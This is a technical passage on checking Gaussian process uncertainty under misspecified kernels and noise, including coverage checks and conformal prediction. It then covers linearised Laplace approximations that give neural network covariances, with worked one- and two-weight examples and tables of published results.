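The squared-exponential kernel is the extreme case because its functions are infinitely smooth. Hadji and Szábo (2019) proved in *Can We Trust Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification from Gaussian Process Priors* that, for a large class of functions, fitting the length-scale does not compensate for this. They used a slightly modified squared-exponential prior in an idealised version of regression, and chose the scale by maximum marginal likelihood. The class consists of self-similar functions, whose Fourier coefficients shrink as a power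 of the frequency and never much faster, so they have some detail at every scale. For every such function, the probability that the 95% credible set contains it tends to zero as the amount of data $n$ grows, even if the set is widened by a factor that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{\log n}$. This happens because maximising the marginal likelihood gives too long a length-scale, which smooths away real detail. For analytic functions, whose coefficients shrink exponentially, the sets do cover the true function after widening by a constant factor.

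Hadji and Szábo proved that two corrections restore coverage, each for a broad class that includes the self-similar functions. The first widens the credible set by a multiple of $\log n$. The second multiplies the fitted scale parameter, which acts like an inverse length-scale, by $\log n$ and widens the set only by a constant. In a regression simulation with noise variance 0.5, they repeated each experiment 100 times and recorded how often 95% intervals contained the function at three inputs, one of them its peak. With 1,000 data points the results were these:

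| Method | Coverage at 0.25 | Coverage at the peak, 0.319 | Coverage at 0.75 | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted squared exponential | 57% | 0% | 97% | 0.18 |
| Intervals widened by $\log n$ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.25 |
| Fitted scale multiplied by $\log n$ | 97% | 50% | 98% | 0.43 |

At the input 0.25, coverage of the uncorrected intervals fell from 84% with 100 points to 57% with 1,000. The first correction makes the intervals seven times as wide, and with the second they still miss the peak half the time. Both corrections are more useful for explaining the failure than for fixing it in practice, because the theorems don't specify the constants.

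Few practitioners know how smooth their function is, so it matters how much damage a wrong smoothness assumption does at ordinary sample sizes. Rivera (2026), in *Robust Prediction Variance Estimation for Gaussian Process Regression Under Covariance Smoothness Misspecification*, measured this with two inputs on the unit square, 36 to 100 data points and 1,000 simulated data sets per setting. The fitted kernel was always the squared exponential, while the true functions came from the same kernel or from progressively rougher Matérn kernels. The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals for the noise-free function at the centre of the square, with 100 data points on a regular grid.

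| True kernel | Uncorrected | Allowing for uncertain hyperparameters | Rivera's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | 94% | 96% | 99% |
| Matérn 5/2 | 88% | 89% | 96% |
| Matérn 3/2 | 82% | 85% | 94% |
| Matérn 1/2 | 63% | 69% | 86% |

The third column comes from a bootstrap that refits the hyperparameters to data simulated from the fitted model. It helps little because every refit uses the same wrong kernel. More data do not help either. Rivera proves that when the smoothness is wrong in this way, the extra prediction error tends to a positive constant as the data become denser. With the roughest functions, the uncorrected coverage at the centre was 62% with 36 points and 63% with 100. The fit also counts short-range variation of the function as noise, which makes the epistemic variance too small, and this error barely shows in held-out outcomes.

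Rivera's own estimator compares the model's variance with its errors in cross-validation, which repeatedly leaves out a fifth of the data and predicts it from the rest. At each training input, it takes the average squared error, subtracts a noise variance estimated from differences between neighbouring measurements, and divides by the model's variance. It limits this ratio to between 0.5 and 4, averages it over nearby inputs and multiplies the model's variance by the result. It also widens the intervals if the residuals have heavier tails than a Gaussian. With the roughest functions, coverage rose from 62–76% to 80–92% across all sample sizes, locations and designs, still short of 95%. At the centre with 100 points, the true error variance was about 4.3 times the model's variance, so the upper limit of 4 prevents a full correction. When the kernel was right, the correction made the intervals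 there 70% longer than necessary.

### When the noise is wrong

A Gaussian process whose kernel has the right form can still give wrong intervals if its noise model is wrong. Papadopoulos repeated the first simulation with ten times the noise standard deviation in a tenth of the measurements, and fitted the hyperparameters by marginal likelihood. The 90% intervals missed 8.5% of outcomes instead of 10%, and the 99% intervals missed 2.6% instead of 1%. The mixed noise has a variance of 0.109 instead of 0.01, and a single Gaussian with about that variance is too wide for the ordinary points and too narrow for the outliers.

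Real data show a similar pattern. Papadopoulos ran ten-fold cross-validation on four small benchmark data sets with 167 to 506 records, using five kernels for each. The 99% intervals missed between 2.6% and 5.6% of outcomes. On house prices and fuel consumption, the 95% intervals were close to their target, so checking only that level would not have revealed the problem. The choice of kernel made little difference (the miss rate for house prices stayed between 2.7% and 2.9%, for example). This suggests that the noise model is the main cause, although the outcomes alone cannot confirm it.

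### Four checks, in order

Start with standardised residuals on data that took no part in fitting the hyperparameters. For each held-out measurement, divide the error by the predicted standard deviation of $y$, noise included. The squares of these values should average about 1. If the data set is too small to split, leave-one-out residuals are available without refitting. With $C = K_{XX}+\sigma^2 I$ as before, the standardised residual of training point $i$ is

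$$z_i = \frac{[C^{-1}y]_i}{\sqrt{[C^{-1}]_{ii}}} .$$

This keeps the hyperparameters fixed, so it is slightly optimistic.

Single residuals don't test correlations. For that, Graziani and Ngom use the Mahalanobis distance, which takes the errors $r$ at all held-out points together:

$$\chi^2 = r^\top (\Sigma_* + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} r .$$

If the model is right, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are held-out points. It takes into account the correlations between errors, which checking each error separately would miss. In the earlier example with training inputs 0 and 2, new measurements at 1 and 1.5 have a predictive correlation of 0.69. If both errors are one standard deviation upwards, $\chi^2$ is 1.2 and the p-value is 0.55. If one is upwards and the other downwards, $\chi^2$ is 6.5 and the p-value is 0.04, although each error is still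 only one standard deviation.

Graziani and Ngom tried this on 80 held-out points from a function that can be differentiated only once. The squared-exponential kernel gave a p-value of 0.0004, a Matérn 5/2 kernel 0.31 and the true Matérn 3/2 kernel 0.46. Since errors that are too large and too small can cancel in the total, they also rotated the residuals into uncorrelated components and checked whether each looked like a draw from a standard Gaussian. For the squared exponential, too many of these components were extreme in both directions. A design algorithm of theirs needed 136 iterations to reach its target with a simple fixed kernel, and 18 when it enlarged the kernel after repeated bad p-values. But with 80 points the test did not reject the Matérn 5/2 kernel, which was also wrong, so a kernel that passes can still have moderate errors.

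The second check is coverage by region, which means grouping the held-out points by distance from the nearest training data, or by parts of the input space that matter for the application, and counting the misses in each group. In Rivera's simulations with the roughest functions and 36 grid points, uncorrected coverage was 62% at the centre and 75% near one edge. For Hadji and Szábo's function, coverage was 97% at one input and zero at the function's peak. An average over all inputs could hide either result. The check should use more than one nominal level, since the 90% intervals in Papadopoulos's simulation with outliers were too wide while the 99% intervals were too narrow. Small groups give only rough estimates, because with 50 points, chance alone moves an observed coverage of 95% by about three percentage points. The check also covers only inputs where measurements exist. Graziani and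 Ngom add that widely spaced held-out points cannot validate predictions over short distances, so some should lie close together.

The next step is to fit a second kernel, preferably a rougher one such as the Matérn 3/2, and repeat both checks. If only one kernel passes, it becomes the reference. If both pass, the difference between their covariances shows how precisely the data determine the reference. In the two-point example, the variance at 1 was 50% larger with the Matérn 3/2 kernel than with the squared exponential, and the correlation between the function's values at 1 and 1.5 was 0.74 instead of 0.91. A network whose covariances lie between those of the two kernels agrees with the reference as closely as can be checked.

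The last step is to average over the hyperparameters, either by sampling them from their posterior or with a bootstrap like the one in Rivera's comparison. This matters most when there are few data. With the right kernel and 36 grid points, allowing for uncertain hyperparameters raised coverage at the centre from 91% to 96%. Averaging does not correct for a wrong kernel. Hadji and Szábo proved coverage for a process that averages over the scale, but only after widening its credible sets by a multiple of $\log n$.

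### Repairs and their limits

The simplest adjustment is to multiply the whole covariance by one factor, either the average squared standardised residual or a value fitted by maximum likelihood. This corrects the overall scale but not the ranking of inputs, and it cannot fix a model whose 90% intervals are too wide and whose 99% intervals are too narrow. *On the Inference of Applying Gaussian Process Modeling to a Deterministic Function* (Wang, 2020) studies the maximum-likelihood version for a fixed function that is somewhat smoother than the process's random draws. It shows that, whatever the assumed ratio of noise to signal, either the predictions converge more slowly than the best possible rate or the intervals are unreliable.

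Scaling the covariance by a single factor also leaves every correlation unchanged, because the covariance and the product of the two standard deviations change by the same factor. Suppose the Matérn 3/2 kernel is right in the two-point example, but we used the squared exponential. Multiplying its covariance by 1.54 corrects the variance at 1 and brings the variance at 1.5 to 0.38, close to the correct 0.41. But the standard deviation of the rise between these inputs becomes 0.34, when it should be 0.54. The rescaled covariance would pass a check of the variances and still be badly overconfident about the rise. Rivera's correction varies with the input, but it also changes only variances.

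Conformal prediction replaces the Gaussian assumption with a ranking of errors. Papadopoulos's version adds a candidate outcome for the new input to the data, then computes every point's leave-one-out error divided by its predicted standard deviation. The 95% interval consists of the candidates whose error is not among the largest 5%. If the old and new points are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the interval contains the true outcome at least 95% of the time, however wrong the kernel and noise model are. On the four benchmark data sets, between 0.5% and 1.2% of outcomes fell outside the 99% intervals. These intervals were wider than the Gaussian process's own. With the squared-exponential kernel, the average width rose from 170 to 253 on a data set of computer processors and from 2.9 to 6.7 on one of servo motors.

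*Conformal Approach To Gaussian Process Surrogate Evaluation With Coverage Guarantees* (Jaber, Blot and colleagues, 2024) uses conformal intervals to judge a Gaussian process and help choose its kernel. The intervals weight errors by the posterior standard deviation, and their widths correlate with the model's actual errors. The method builds on the jackknife+, which refits the model with each training point left out in turn and guarantees only 90% coverage for a nominal 95% interval.

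Conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over inputs, so coverage can be too high where data are dense and too low where they are sparse. The guarantee also fails if the new inputs come from a different distribution, and Rivera points out that the exchangeability it requires does not hold when an experimenter fixes the measurement locations and the prediction point in advance. Conformal prediction therefore can't be used to judge uncertainty in a gap between the data. Its intervals describe outcomes and do not separate noise from epistemic uncertainty. Most importantly, it gives an interval for each new input but no covariance between inputs. It can show that a reference's variances are wrong, but it can't provide a corrected covariance matrix to compare with the network's.

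### How much a disagreement counts

When data are simulated from a Gaussian process with known kernel, hyperparameters and noise, the formula gives the exact posterior covariance. Any difference from it is an error in the network's covariance, so benchmarks built on such data can score a network directly. On real data, the Gaussian process is itself a fallible model. A disagreement is evidence against the network only in regions where the process has passed its checks, and only if it is larger than the differences between kernels that also passed. New measurements there can then show which model is more accurate. Where measurement is impossible, the comparison shows only that the network and the process rest on different assumptions.

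## Getting a covariance from a trained network with the Laplace approximation

A Gaussian process needs a kernel, which a trained network doesn't have. The Laplace approximation gets a covariance from the curvature of the network's training loss at the final weights. The data determine a weight closely if changing it raises the loss steeply, and only loosely if many values fit about equally well. In the form described here, the method needs no retraining and leaves the network's predictions unchanged.

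The Laplace approximation, which replaces a distribution with a Gaussian at its peak, dates back to the eighteenth century. David MacKay applied it to neural networks in 1992, using networks small enough that he could compute all the second derivatives. It became practical for modern networks much later, as Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2021) recount in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*. Three other works did much to revive it. *Approximate Inference Turns Deep Networks into Gaussian Processes* (Khan, Abedi and colleagues, 2019) connected it to Gaussian processes, *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Li and colleagues, 2019) tested it on regression, and *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) introduced a software library for it.

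### From the loss to a Gaussian over the weights

As explained earlier, training with weight decay minimises the negative log posterior when the noise and the prior on the weights are Gaussian. If $\delta$ is the prior precision of each weight (one over its prior variance), this is, up to a constant,

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i - f(x_i,\theta)\big)^2 + \frac{\delta}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

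At the MAP weights $\theta^*$ the gradient of $L$ is zero, so a second-order expansion has no linear term:

$$L(\theta) \approx L(\theta^*) + \tfrac12(\theta-\theta^*)^\top H\,(\theta-\theta^*),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$ at $\theta^*$. The posterior is proportional to $e^{-L}$, and the exponential of a negative quadratic is a Gaussian. Its mean is $\theta^*$ and its covariance is $H^{-1}$. Foong and Daxberger and their colleagues both print a minus sign in front of this inverse. That is a slip, since it would make every variance negative.

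The model $f(x) = w^2x$ shows each step with a single weight. It is a line through the origin, but like a deep network it is nonlinear in its weight. Take prior precision 1, noise variance 0.1 and one observation, $y=2$ at $x=1$. Then

$$L(w) = 5(2-w^2)^2 + \tfrac12 w^2, \qquad L'(w) = w\,(20w^2-39), \qquad L''(w) = 60w^2 - 39 .$$

The minimum is at $w^2 = 1.95$, slightly below 2 because the prior pulls the weight towards zero. The Hessian there is $117-39=78$, so the Laplace approximation is a Gaussian for $w$ with mean 1.396 and variance $1/78$.

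The Gaussian leaves out a second minimum at $w=-1.396$. This doesn't affect the covariance of the predictions here, because both minima give the same line and the same covariance.

### The Gauss-Newton matrix and the linearised network

Write $g(x)$ for the gradient of the network's output at input $x$ with respect to its weights, evaluated at $\theta^*$. The Hessian has three parts:

$$H = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i g(x_i)\,g(x_i)^\top \;-\; \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i \big(y_i - f(x_i,\theta^*)\big)\,\nabla^2_\theta f(x_i,\theta^*) \;+\; \delta I .$$

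The middle part needs second derivatives of the network, which are expensive. Dropping it leaves the Gauss-Newton matrix plus the prior precision, and the inverse of that sum is the covariance $S$ of the weights:

$$S = \Big(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i g(x_i)\,g(x_i)^\top + \delta I\Big)^{-1}.$$

In the example the gradient is $2wx$, whose square at $x=1$ is $4 \times 1.95 = 7.8$. The Gauss-Newton value is therefore $7.8/0.1 + 1 = 79$ instead of 78. The difference of 1 is the residual of 0.05 times the second derivative of 2, divided by 0.1.

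The usual justification, which Khan and colleagues also give, is that the dropped part is small when the network fits the data well. Immer and colleagues object that residuals of exactly zero would mean the network had fitted the noise. They point out that the dropped part also vanishes for any model that is linear in its weights. On this reading, the Gauss-Newton matrix is the exact curvature of a different model, the network's first-order expansion around the trained weights:

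$$f_{\text{lin}}(x,\theta) = f(x,\theta^*) + g(x)^\top(\theta-\theta^*).$$

The Gauss-Newton value can also be used as a precision when training stops away from a minimum. If training in the example had stopped at $w=0.8$, the Hessian would be $-0.6$, which can't be a precision because it is negative, while the Gauss-Newton value would be 26.6.

The linearised output is a linear function of Gaussian weights, so it is Gaussian too. Its mean is the network's own prediction, and its covariance between any two inputs is

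$$\Sigma(x,x') = g(x)^\top S\, g(x').$$

This is the linearised Laplace covariance, and like the Gaussian process formula it leaves out the noise. At $x=3$ the squared gradient in the example is $7.8 \times 9 = 70.2$, so the prediction of 5.85 has variance $70.2/79 = 0.889$. The covariance between $f(1)$ and $f(3)$ is $23.4/79 = 0.296$, and their correlation is 1, as it must be for a line through the origin. With one weight we can integrate the true posterior numerically. The exact variance at $x=3$ is 0.914, so the linearised value is about 3% too low.

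### The same covariance from a Gaussian process

Before any data, the weight's prior variance of 1 gives the linearised model a prior covariance of $7.8\,xx'$. With that as the kernel, the Gaussian process formula gives

$$\Sigma(3,3) = 70.2 - \frac{23.4^2}{7.8+0.1} = 70.2 - 69.311 = 0.889,$$

the same number as before. The agreement holds for any network. Stack the training gradients as the rows of a matrix $J$ and define the kernel

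$$k(x,x') = \frac{1}{\delta}\, g(x)^\top g(x').$$

A standard identity for matrix inverses gives

$$S = \frac1\delta I - \frac1\delta J^\top\Big(\frac1\delta JJ^\top + \sigma^2 I\Big)^{-1} J\,\frac1\delta .$$

Multiplying by $g(x)^\top$ on the left and $g(x')$ on the right turns this into $K_{**} - K_{*X}(K_{XX}+\sigma^2I)^{-1}K_{X*}$, the posterior covariance of a Gaussian process. Its kernel is the trained network's tangent kernel (the inner product of the network's gradients at two inputs) scaled by the prior variance. Theories of infinitely wide networks use the same kernel, but with gradients taken at the random starting weights instead of the trained ones.

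The Gaussian process's predictive mean can differ from the network's prediction, depending on how the process is set up. Khan and colleagues fit the process to transformed outcomes, $\tilde y_i = y_i - f(x_i,\theta^*) + g(x_i)^\top\theta^*$. In the example, the transformed outcome is 3.95 and the process predicts 3.9 at $x=1$, where the network predicts 1.95. Immer and colleagues keep the original outcomes and give the process a prior mean, here $-1.95x$, so it also predicts 1.95. Both approaches give the same covariance.

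Comparing a linearised Laplace covariance with an ordinary Gaussian process means comparing two kernels, one that the network learned and one that somebody chose. The learned kernel depends on the outcomes, because they determine the trained weights, whereas the kernel of a Gaussian process with fixed hyperparameters does not. If the measurement had been 4 instead of 2, the learned kernel would have been $15.8\,xx'$.

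Both forms give the exact covariance of the linearised model. The first requires inverting a matrix with one row per weight, and the second a matrix with one row per training case, so the natural choice is to invert the smaller one. Both need one backward pass per training case to collect the gradients. On a small network it is worth computing both, because any difference beyond rounding error means there is a mistake in the code.

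### Why sampling the weights underfits

A more obvious way to get predictions from a Gaussian over the weights is to draw weight settings from it, run the original network with each, and take the mean and covariance of the outputs. Foong and colleagues call this sampled Laplace. One would expect it to be more accurate because it avoids linearising the network. It causes no problem in the one-weight example, where it gives a variance of 0.891 at $x=3$.

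The result changes when the slope is a product of two weights, $f(x)=w_1w_2x$, with the same data, noise and prior. One of the two minima is at $w_1=w_2=1.378$, where the slope is 1.9. Raising both weights equally changes the slope, and the Gaussian approximation has precision 39 in that direction. Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same small amount leaves the slope unchanged to first order, so the Gauss-Newton matrix is zero in that direction and the Gaussian keeps the prior's variance of 1.

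A draw of 1.4 standard deviations along the flat direction gives weights of about 2.38 and 0.38, whose product is 0.90. To keep the slope at 1.9, the second weight would have had to fall only to 0.80. The settings that give the same line form a curve, and the Gaussian spreads along its straight tangent. The effect on the prediction at the training input is large:

| Method | Mean of $f(1)$ | Variance of $f(1)$ |
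|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 1.88 | 0.101 |
| Linearised Laplace | 1.90 | 0.097 |
| Sampled Laplace | 1.41 | 0.598 |
| Sampled Laplace, prior precision raised to 100 | 1.90 | 0.028 |

Sampling from the Laplace approximation gives a mean almost two noise standard deviations away from a measurement of 2, and a variance six times the correct value. This is underfitting, because most of the sampled functions no longer fit the data. Raising the prior precision after training reduces the spread of the samples along the flat direction and restores the mean, but it cuts the variance to less than a third of the correct value.

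*Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani et al., 2024) gives the general form of this argument. It splits the weight space into directions that change the predictions at the training inputs and flat directions that, to first order, do not. Along the flat directions, the Laplace covariance equals the prior covariance. Moving the weights along them doesn't change the linearised network's predictions at the training inputs, so it can't worsen that network's fit. It does change the original network's predictions, because they are nonlinear in the weights. In a large network most directions are flat. For example, a network with 8 inputs, two hidden layers of 50 units and one output has 3,051 weights, so with 500 training cases at least 2,551 directions keep the prior variance. Roy and colleagues tested this explanation by adding training data while keeping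 the network size fixed, which leaves fewer flat directions, and found that sampled Laplace underfitted less.

Immer and colleagues also recommend predicting with the linearised network, but for a different reason. They argue that if the Gauss-Newton matrix is the curvature of the linearised model, then the Gaussian is that model's posterior, and predictions should come from the same model. Their example is a classifier with output $5\tanh(wx+b)$, trained on data that step from 0 to 1. The true posterior allows only positive slopes. The Gaussian is symmetric and also covers negative slopes, for which the original network predicts a step in the wrong direction. The linearised network extrapolates from the trained weights, and its predictions stay sensible.

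Linearised Laplace has mostly outperformed sampled Laplace in published experiments. Foong and colleagues found that it did much better on standard regression benchmarks. On a one-dimensional problem, they left sampled Laplace out of the plot because its error bars would have filled the whole figure. Immer and colleagues compared the two methods on eight small classification data sets, using the same Gaussian for both, and sampling gave the worse held-out likelihood on all eight. On handwritten digits, Roy and colleagues measured an accuracy of 15% with sampling and 93% with linearisation. On CIFAR-10, they had to raise the prior precision to get meaningful samples at all, and they note that doing so shrinks the predictive uncertainty almost to zero.

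Roy and colleagues also built a sampler that follows the curved families of equivalent weights in many small steps. Linearised Laplace corresponds to taking one step. Their sampler used the original network and reached 99% on the digits. This supports the view that the shape of the Gaussian causes the trouble, rather than the network's nonlinearity itself.

In a more recent regression comparison, Weber and colleagues, whose software was mentioned earlier, trained a small tanh network on noisy samples of a sine curve and computed the full Gauss-Newton matrix. The table gives the negative log-likelihood (lower is better) for four ways of tuning the approximation.

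| Tuned quantity | Tuning objective | Linearised | Sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior precision | Marginal likelihood | 0.85 | 4.30 |
| Prior precision | Predictive likelihood | 1.44 | 2.12 |
| Prior precision and noise | Marginal likelihood | 0.90 | 4.36 |
| Prior precision and noise | Predictive likelihood | 0.51 | 3.44 |

With the full curvature matrix, linearisation did better than sampling every time, though the size of the difference depended heavily on the tuning. When Weber and colleagues kept only the diagonal of the matrix, sampling did better in two of the four settings. The case for linearising is therefore strongest with the full matrix, which is the better reference when the network is small enough.

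*Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Tensor Network Kernel Machines* (Saiapin and Batselier, 2026) applies linearised Laplace to kernel models instead of neural networks. The weights in these models multiply one another, much as in the two-weight example. The method matched or beat Gaussian processes on standard regression benchmarks, though these benchmarks barely test the covariance between predictions.

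### Noise variance and prior precision

The noise variance and the prior precision $\delta$ set the scale of the Laplace covariance. Where the data determine the function, the variance is nearly proportional to the noise variance. In the one-weight example, doubling the noise variance with the trained weight held fixed raises the variance at $x=3$ from 0.889 to 1.755, while halving the prior precision instead raises it only to 0.894. At an input whose gradient is orthogonal to all the training gradients, the variance is $g(x)^\top g(x)/\delta$, so halving $\delta$ doubles it and the noise variance has no effect. Tuning the noise variance on held-out points close to the training data therefore doesn't check the scale of the variance further away.

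Weight decay links the noise variance $\sigma^2$ to the prior precision $\delta$, but the exact relation depends on how the software defines the loss. If the loss is half the mean squared error plus half the weight decay times the sum of squared weights, the weight decay equals $\sigma^2\delta/n$, where $n$ is the number of training cases. With 1,000 training cases, a noise variance of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, the matching prior precision is 1. Omitting $n$ would make it a thousand times too small. Many users retune the precision after training, which often helps, but the trained weights are then no longer exactly the MAP weights for the new precision.

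Daxberger and colleagues describe two ways to tune. One is to maximise the likelihood of validation data. The other is to maximise the marginal likelihood, which the Gaussian at the MAP weights also approximates:

$$\log p(\mathcal D) \approx \log p(\mathcal D\mid\theta^*) + \log p(\theta^*) + \frac{P}{2}\log 2\pi - \frac12\log\lvert S^{-1}\rvert ,$$

where $P$ is the number of weights. The determinant plays the same part as the complexity term for a Gaussian process, since it penalises a model whose data pin down the weights much more tightly than the prior did. The formula needs no validation data, and one can even maximise it during training.

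In the one-weight example, the Laplace approximation gives a marginal likelihood of 0.053, while the exact value is 0.108. It is about half the exact value because it counts only one of the two equivalent minima. This rarely matters for tuning, because the missing factor is the same for every value of the prior precision. Maximising over the prior precision with the weight held at its trained value of 1.396 gives 0.51, which corresponds to a prior standard deviation of 1.40, about the size of the weight itself.

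Neither objective is clearly better in the table above. Tuning by marginal likelihood gave the better linearised result when the noise was fixed, but tuning by predictive likelihood did better when the noise was also tuned. Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues (2024) note in *FSP-Laplace* that the Laplace marginal likelihood can be computed exactly only for small networks and has known problems with normalisation layers.

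### A Gaussian process prior for the network

Cinquin and colleagues object more fundamentally to the prior itself. Almost every Laplace approximation gives all weights the same independent Gaussian prior, because nobody knows what a good prior on an individual weight would be. In the one-weight model, for example, a prior precision of 1 on $w$ led to a prior variance of 7.8 on the slope of the linearised model, a value nobody chose.

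FSP-Laplace places the prior on the function instead. The user picks a Gaussian process with mean $\mu$ and kernel $k$, and trains the network to minimise

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i\big(y_i-f(x_i,\theta)\big)^2 + \frac12\lVert f(\cdot,\theta)-\mu\rVert_k^2 .$$

The last term is the kernel's squared norm, which is large for functions that are implausible under the Gaussian process. It usually has no closed form, so the method approximates it from the network's values at a set of context points $C$, as $(f_C-\mu_C)^\top K_{CC}^{-1}(f_C-\mu_C)$. Linearising the trained network makes this penalty quadratic in the weights, and the Laplace steps are then the same as before.

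For the line, take the kernel $xx'$. A slope $a$ then has squared norm $a^2$, and training minimises $5(2-w^2)^2+\tfrac12w^4$, which gives a slope of 1.818. The precision of the weight is $4w^2(10+1)$, and the variance at $x=3$ is

$$\frac{9\times4w^2}{4w^2\times 11} = 0.818 .$$

The weight cancels, and 0.818 is exactly the variance of a Gaussian process with kernel $xx'$. A real network matches its Gaussian process less closely. Cinquin and colleagues show that the linearised model keeps only the part of the prior that the network's gradients can express and assigns no variance to the rest.

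In their experiments, the method improved on standard methods where the kernel encoded real knowledge, such as the period of a signal, and was competitive elsewhere. It is useful for checking a network against a Gaussian process because both can start from the same prior, which removes one common cause of disagreement. However, it requires a new training run, because the predictions change along with the covariance.

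### What the approximation leaves out

Separate minima of a deep network can describe different functions, unlike the two minima of the one-weight model, which describe the same line. Disagreement between these functions is part of the epistemic uncertainty. A single Laplace approximation covers only the neighbourhood of one minimum, so it omits this disagreement even if its curvature matrix is exact.

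Flat directions in the loss still affect the Laplace covariance after linearisation. In the two-weight model, weights of 2.76 and 0.69 give the same line as two weights of 1.378. The tangent kernel is $8.1\,xx'$ at the first pair and $3.8\,xx'$ at the second, so the prior variance of the function is more than twice as large at the first pair. One observation nearly removes this difference, leaving a variance at $x=3$ of 0.889 in one case and 0.877 in the other, but the difference would remain in any direction the data don't constrain. Weight decay favours the balanced pair, but only if training continues long enough to reach it. Roy and colleagues point out that the Laplace covariance therefore depends on which of many equivalent settings the optimiser finds.

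Stopping training early also breaks the assumption that the gradient of the loss is zero. Suppose training stops at $w=1.2$ in the one-weight example. The linearised variance at $x=3$ is 0.885, almost unchanged, but the prediction is 4.32 instead of the 5.85 that the MAP weight would give, an error of 1.6 standard deviations. Immer and colleagues suggest correcting this by fitting the linearised model to the data. For regression this takes a single linear solve, and in the example it moves the prediction to 5.82. A large gap between the refitted and original predictions is a warning that the network was still some way from a minimum.

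Foong and colleagues used only tanh networks for their Laplace experiments because ReLU units caused problems with the linearisation. A ReLU unit outputs zero below a threshold and rises linearly above it, so some gradients jump at the threshold, which can make the variance jump too.

### How the variance shrinks with more data

Every training case adds one term to the Gauss-Newton matrix, so the variance falls as data are added. In the example, the variance at $x=3$ is 0.889 with one observation at $x=1$, 0.090 with ten and 0.009 with a hundred. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, derive the same $1/n$ rate for Bayesian linear regression. They also tested linearised Laplace on a tanh network with 50 hidden units, using between 5 and 500 training points from a two-class toy problem. The curvature grew in proportion to $n$, and the average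 variance of the network's outputs approached $1/n$ for every prior precision they tried. With few data, the prior dominated and the variance fell more slowly.

Other methods gave different results on larger networks. Rosso and colleagues trained image classifiers on a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the CIFAR-10 data and measured the epistemic uncertainty from dropout, deep ensembles and posterior sampling. It usually followed a power of $n$, but the exponent changed with the architecture, the dropout rate and the optimiser. With an optimiser that seeks flat minima, epistemic uncertainty increased as they added data. When they fine-tuned a language model, Phi-2, and applied a Laplace approximation to the few weights they had added, the uncertainty did not change with the amount of data. They suspect that the enormous pretraining set had already saturated it. The exponents describe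 entropy in classification, so they don't carry over directly to regression variances.

The $1/n$ rate of a linearised Laplace reference depends on holding the set of gradients fixed, but a real network's gradients change each time it trains on more data. If an ensemble's variance falls more slowly than the Laplace variance as the training set grows, the ensemble is therefore not necessarily wrong. The comparison needs a retrained network and recomputed gradients at each data size.

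## Choosing a cheaper Laplace approximation for a large network

For a network with a million weights, which is small by current standards, the covariance matrix $S$ of the weights has $10^{12}$ entries. It fills four terabytes in single precision, and inverting it takes more than $10^{17}$ operations. The equivalent calculation with one row per training case is also hard on a large data set. YearPredictionMSD, a benchmark for predicting a song's release year from 90 audio features, has 463,715 training cases, so the matrix would fill about 860 gigabytes.

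The full linearised covariance can be computed with either a matrix that has one row per weight or a matrix that has one row per training case, so only one of them has to be small. With 2,000 training cases, the second matrix takes 16 megabytes in single precision, however many weights the network has. Raha, Khare and Patra (2026), in *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations*, used it to compute full linearised covariances for networks with up to 1.7 million weights. Anyone with a few thousand training cases can do the same instead of approximating the covariance further.

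One shortcut is to use only some of the training cases. This can raise the variances but can't lower them, because adding a measurement never raises a variance. The other shortcuts keep all the data and simplify the weights or the kernel.

### The shortcuts on a model with two weights

The line $f(x)=a+bx$ shows what each shortcut does. Take prior precision 1 for both weights, noise variance 0.1 and training inputs 1 and 2. The precision matrix and its inverse are

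$$S^{-1} = \begin{bmatrix} 21 & 30 \\ 30 & 51 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad S = \begin{bmatrix} 0.298 & -0.175 \\ -0.175 & 0.123 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The errors in the intercept and the slope have a correlation of −0.92, because a line with a higher intercept must have a lower slope to fit the data. The table compares the predictive covariance at three inputs. Its last column gives the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) of the error in the 3×3 covariance matrix, divided by the norm of the full matrix.

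| Method | Variance of $f(0)$ | Variance of $f(1.5)$ | Variance of $f(4)$ | Correlation of $f(0)$ and $f(4)$ | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full covariance | 0.298 | 0.048 | 0.860 | −0.80 | 0 |
| Training case at 2 only | 0.804 | 0.113 | 1.118 | −0.81 | 0.77 |
| Diagonal | 0.048 | 0.092 | 0.361 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Slope only, intercept fixed | 0 | 0.044 | 0.314 | undefined | 0.78 |
| Direction of steepest curvature | 0.004 | 0.047 | 0.222 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
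| Best single direction | 0.227 | 0.002 | 0.843 | −1.00 | 0.12 |
| Nyström, one point at 2 | 0.003 | 0.046 | 0.235 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Variational, one inducing input at 2 | 0.803 | 0.096 | 1.035 | −0.85 | 0.76 |

### Diagonal and Kronecker-factored curvature

The diagonal approximation keeps the diagonal of the precision matrix and discards every dependency between weights. Each weight then gets the variance it would have if all the others were known, which is too small. For the intercept it is $1/21=0.048$ instead of 0.298. The variance of a prediction can still be too large. Between the training inputs, errors in the intercept and slope largely cancel, but the approximation omits the correlation that makes them cancel, so the variance at 1.5 nearly doubles. At 0 and 4 the variance is far too small, and the correlation between those two predictions changes sign.

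Kronecker-factored curvature (KFAC) keeps one block of the precision matrix for each layer and discards dependencies between layers. A layer's gradient is the product of the layer's inputs and the sensitivity of the network's output to the layer's units, and KFAC simplifies each block by averaging these two factors separately over the data, as if they were independent. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, this replaces a block of $10^{12}$ entries with two matrices of a million entries each. In the last layer of a regression network with one output, the sensitivity is always 1, so KFAC's block is exact if the bias counts as an extra input.

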